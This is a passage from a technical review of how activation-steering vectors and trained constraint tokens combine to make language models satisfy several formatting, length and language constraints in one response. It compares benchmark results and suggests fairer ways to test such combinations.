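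Many requests carry more than one constraint. In IFEval, 56.4 percent of prompts have one constraint, 33.1 percent have two and 10.5 percent have three, according to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). Written constraints become harder to satisfy as they accumulate. *ComplexIF* (2026) attributes the difficulty of its benchmark, which consists of conversations with many constraints, to the number of constraints rather than the length of the conversation.

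### Adding vectors at one layer or at several

Suppose u₁ and u₂ are the directions for two constraints, with weights c₁ and c₂. The simplest method adds both at the same layer:

x + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

The alternative is to add c₁u₁ at one layer, let the model compute the layers in between, and add c₂u₂ at a later one.

At a single layer, the vectors leave each other's projections unchanged only if they are at right angles. In a toy model with two numbers per token, let u₁ be (1, 0), set both weights to 5 and start from an activation of (0, 0). Each vector alone would give a projection of 5 on its own direction. The result of adding both depends on u₂:

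| u₂ | Cosine similarity to u₁ | Total added | Projection on each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (5, 5) | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (8, 4) | 8 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (2, 4) | 2 |

Adding vectors that point in similar directions steers the model too strongly, while adding vectors that partly oppose each other cancels much of their effect. *ORBIT* (2026), for example, reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between vectors for a concise and an expert tone at one layer, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone. If the vectors differ in magnitude, the larger one dominates the sum.

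Different weights can correct the projections. With a similarity of 0.6, weights of 3.125 bring both projections to 5. With −0.6, both weights have to rise to 12.5, and the total change is (5, 10), more than twice as long as the change either vector would need alone. Opposed directions therefore bring a greater risk of oversteering even when the weights are calculated correctly. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proposes a correction of this kind, which converts the activation into a separate coordinate for each attribute, changes those coordinates and converts the result back.

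Using separate layers avoids adding the vectors together directly, but the later vector is still added to an activation that the earlier one has changed. Suppose a token would normally reach layer 18 with a projection of 4 on the lowercase direction, and steering at layer 12 raises this to 7. A fixed weight of 6 at layer 18 then gives 13 instead of 10. The formula that Stolfo and colleagues use for format sets the weight from the current projection, so it would reduce the weight to 3 and still reach a target of 10.

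That formula guarantees the target projection only for the vector added last. In the toy model with opposed directions, suppose both targets are 5 and the vectors are added one after the other. Adding the first gives (5, 0), which has a projection of −3 on u₂. The second vector therefore gets a weight of 8, which moves the activation to (0.2, 6.4). The projection on u₂ is now 5, but the projection on u₁ has fallen from 5 to 0.2.

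### The two pairings on Phi-3

Stolfo and colleagues first steered for format and length together, using all 13 types of format instruction (counting languages as one). They added each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. In the second test, they steered for lowercase text and the exclusion of a word together.

Compliance with both constraints improved in both tests, but the format result is an average across types. When the prompt omits the constraint, five of the 13 format types, including JSON, have no layer in Phi-3 where steering helps, so the average can't show that the JSON and brevity vectors work together.

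The length vector may also have helped some formats indirectly. A shorter response is less likely to contain a comma or a capital letter, but it has less room for 15 highlighted passages when the instruction demands them. Comparing the format scores with the scores for the length vector alone would show how much of the gain came from brevity.

Neither test paired two formats or two words, so the formula for format weights was not tested on two vectors in the same response, where one could undo the other. Stolfo and colleagues expect problems with conflicting instructions but did not test any.

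### Why they did not merge the vectors

Stolfo and colleagues kept the vectors apart because of an earlier result from *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024). In that paper, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward or away from five behaviours: short-sightedness about rewards (myopia), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. The model answered questions with "yes" or "no", or with "A" or "B".

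They merged the five vectors in eight ways, by summing or averaging them, with or without individual weights, and then adding or subtracting the result. At layer 15, only myopia still showed substantial effects in the intended direction. None of the merged vectors kept a substantial effect on wealth seeking, and adding them generally made anti-immigration answers less common instead of more common. Some merged vectors made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

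Van der Weij and colleagues then added one vector at each of layers 11 to 15. Steering worked about as well for myopia and wealth seeking as it had with single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less reliable. There was no effect on sycophancy, but its vector had barely worked alone either. They had expected vectors in neighbouring layers to interfere with one another, but any interference seemed to do little harm.

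The comparison puts merging at some disadvantage. Averaging five vectors leaves each with a fifth of its weight, so weaker effects would be expected. The researchers also tried 81 overall strengths with separate layers, but only eight merged vectors. The study is weak evidence about whether merging would fail for, say, lowercase text and brevity over a whole response, because none of the behaviours is a constraint on form and each answer was a single choice.

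### Trained tokens for several constraints

Radevski and colleagues ran the largest test on real constraints, using trained input tokens that each replace one written instruction. To combine constraints, they put another trained token between the instruction tokens, where it works somewhat like the word "and". They trained this joining token on pairs of constraints, keeping the model and the other tokens fixed, so that the model's predictions would match those it makes when given both written instructions.

 

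The paper gives the number of constraints as 15 but lists 17: five languages, four ranges of length in words, three kinds of letter case and five sentence counts. Four constraints played no part in training the joining token: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. They are "new" in the table, which gives the percentage of responses from Qwen3 8B that met every constraint:

| Method | Two familiar | Two, at least one new | Three familiar | Three, at least one new |
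|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens with the joining token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Joining token and written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Summed activation vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The vectors' very poor result in the last row is hard to interpret. Even the few responses that met every constraint had an average quality rating of 1.1 out of 5, so the steering had evidently ruined the text. The table of single-constraint results omits these vectors, so they may have failed even with one constraint at a time. The study also doesn't test the vectors of Stolfo and colleagues or their use of separate layers. Its vectors come from the contrastive activation addition code of Panickssery and colleagues, and the paper cites Stolfo and colleagues only beside the row for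 written instructions, which is ordinary prompting.

With the tokens, a model can meet several exact constraints in one response without having them written out. The tokens' advantage over written instructions varies by model. When three constraints were combined and at least one was new, the tokens scored slightly lower than the instructions in Llama 3 8B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 3 4B. On combinations with a new constraint, the tokens and instructions together scored higher than the instructions alone in all seven models.

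Results also depend on token order. With three constraints in Qwen3 8B, the best and worst orders differed by more than 20 percentage points on average. When Radevski and colleagues added JSON as a fourth constraint in Qwen3 14B, the tokens alone passed 53.5 percent of the tests, compared with 64.4 percent for written instructions and 67.5 percent for both together.

### Language and brevity

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the format and length test with plain vectors. They made a conciseness vector from IFEval base queries with and without phrases such as "Be concise", and language vectors from translated sentences. They added the language vector at layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and the conciseness vector at layer 14. They also tested a larger Llama model and two Qwen models.

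In all four models, the two vectors together did worse on average than a written request for both properties. One response listed as a success is a short answer in German to a question about vaccination and herd immunity, but it contains grammatical errors and never mentions herd immunity.

The score combines the share of responses in the right language, the average reduction in length and the average relevance, so it doesn't measure how often a single response was both short and in the right language. For example, if the instructions asked for short responses in German, and half the responses were long and in German while the other half were short and in English, both averages would look fairly good even though no response met both demands.

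Kang and colleagues suggest, on evidence they call preliminary, that vectors combine better when they are closer to right angles. The language and conciseness vectors were nearly at right angles in most layers but slightly aligned in the late ones. The language vector and one that suppresses refusals were closer to right angles, and combining them beat prompting. But models often refuse the written version of that request, which makes prompting easy to beat. The alignment between language and conciseness also appears in later layers than those where the researchers added the vectors, so it is a doubtful explanation for that pair's weaker result.

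### Strengths that change during the response

Once a vector has had its effect, its strength can be reduced so that it interferes less with another vector. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, 2024) tested this in Mistral 7B by combining a language with either informal or unsafe answers. Of these attributes, only language counts as a format constraint.

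The vector's weight at each step is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without strong steering, a measure of how much they differ, up to a maximum of 2. Suppose the unsteered model gives "Two" a probability of 0.9 and the Italian "Due" 0.1, and steering reverses them. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, so the vector is applied strongly. Once the answer is in Italian, steering may only change the probabilities of two Italian words from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.05, which lowers the weight to about 0.02.

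Scalena and colleagues calculate each vector's weight from that vector's own effect. In most cases this gave the best balance between control and fluency, and the weights usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens. Steering only the first token was not enough. In one example, steering toward Italian produced "Due", and the model continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Because each weight depends on its own vector's effect, the method does not directly account for how the vectors affect each other.

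In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) address that problem by training a gate for each attribute. They keep the plain difference vector at every layer, and the gate sets the vector's strength from the current activation, much as in a PSR model. Unlike in a PSR model, the strength can be negative.

For single attributes, gated steering beat steering at a constant strength in all nine models tested. This comparison isolates the effect of timing, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte changed the direction and the timing together. However, the comparison covers languages and behaviours, not formats.

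To combine attributes, the researchers trained the gates together, with both vectors active. They paired nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or informal and funny or serious. The scores combine success on each attribute with relevance, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained after the first | 78.3 |
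| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| *ORBIT*, which rotates activations instead of adding vectors | 48.2 |

Separate training works less well because each gate is trained only on activations that no other vector has changed. The vectors were mostly close to perpendicular, so that property alone does not make them combine well. After joint training in Llama 3.1 8B, the gates more often had opposite signs, and the average product of their strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, so they had adapted to each other and were not simply active at different times.

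Joint training also reduced the harm steering did to test scores. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7 percent without steering, 63.9 percent with jointly trained gates for two attributes, and 41.6 percent with constant strengths. But each combination needs its own training, and IFEval's 25 instruction types form 300 pairs. Gurgurov and colleagues did not test JSON, length limits or required words, so we can only infer that joint training would help with those constraints.

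### Constraints that conflict

Some constraints contradict each other. JSON requires double quotation marks around every label and every piece of text, so no answer in words can be valid JSON without them. An empty pair of braces would meet both constraints but wouldn't answer anything. Other constraints seem incompatible but can be met together. A response wrapped in double quotation marks can be valid JSON, because a quoted piece of text is valid JSON on its own.

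Constraints can also conflict when one breaks the conventions of another. Radevski and colleagues point out that title case clashes with German, which normally capitalises nouns but not most other words. A model can write German in title case, but the language vector may reinforce the normal capitalisation.

The angle between two vectors does not show whether their constraints conflict. Xie's vectors for lowercase and capitals point in fairly similar directions, although no text with letters can satisfy both constraints. Adding them would strengthen the component they share but would not determine which case the model uses.

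When constraints conflict, a written prompt can specify which one takes priority, or the model can point out the contradiction. Adding vectors together sets no such priority, and the outcome depends on their strengths. A test of conflicts should therefore specify which constraint should take priority, vary the strengths and check whether the text stays readable. IFEval is poorly suited to this because it excludes illogical combinations of constraints.

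### How to test a combination fairly

When constraints are compatible, the main measure should be the share of responses that meet all of them. IFEval reports this as prompt-level accuracy, alongside the share of individual instructions followed. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Llama 3.1 8B followed 81.5 percent of the written instructions but followed every instruction in only 73.5 percent of prompts.

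If two constraints are satisfied independently, the rate at which both are satisfied is the product of their individual rates. For example, rates of 90 and 60 percent would give a joint rate of 54 percent. The joint rate can be higher even if neither vector helps the other, because some requests make both constraints easy to satisfy. A stricter comparison would start with the requests where each vector works alone and count how many still satisfy both constraints when the vectors are used together.

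The results for Qwen3 8B allow a rough version of the product test. Single tokens for familiar constraints passed 94.7 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts 89.7 percent for two constraints and 84.9 for three. With the joining token, the actual rates were 90.9 and 83.1, so combining the constraints caused almost no extra failures. Without it, they were 81.3 and 59.6, which suggests that the constraints interfered with each other.

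Multiplying the pass rates for single constraints also predicts a low joint rate for difference vectors. In the 2026 reproduction, format vectors passed 29.0 percent of the tests in Phi-3, and written instructions passed 72.5 percent. If combining two such constraints did no harm, both would be met about 8 percent of the time with vectors and 53 percent with written instructions. A study needs to compare the measured joint rate for vectors with both figures, because a rate of 8 percent would match the product and still be far below prompting. It also needs several hundred requests, because 8 successes in 100 are hard to distinguish from 4. IFEval's roughly 236 prompts with two or three constraints would be a start.
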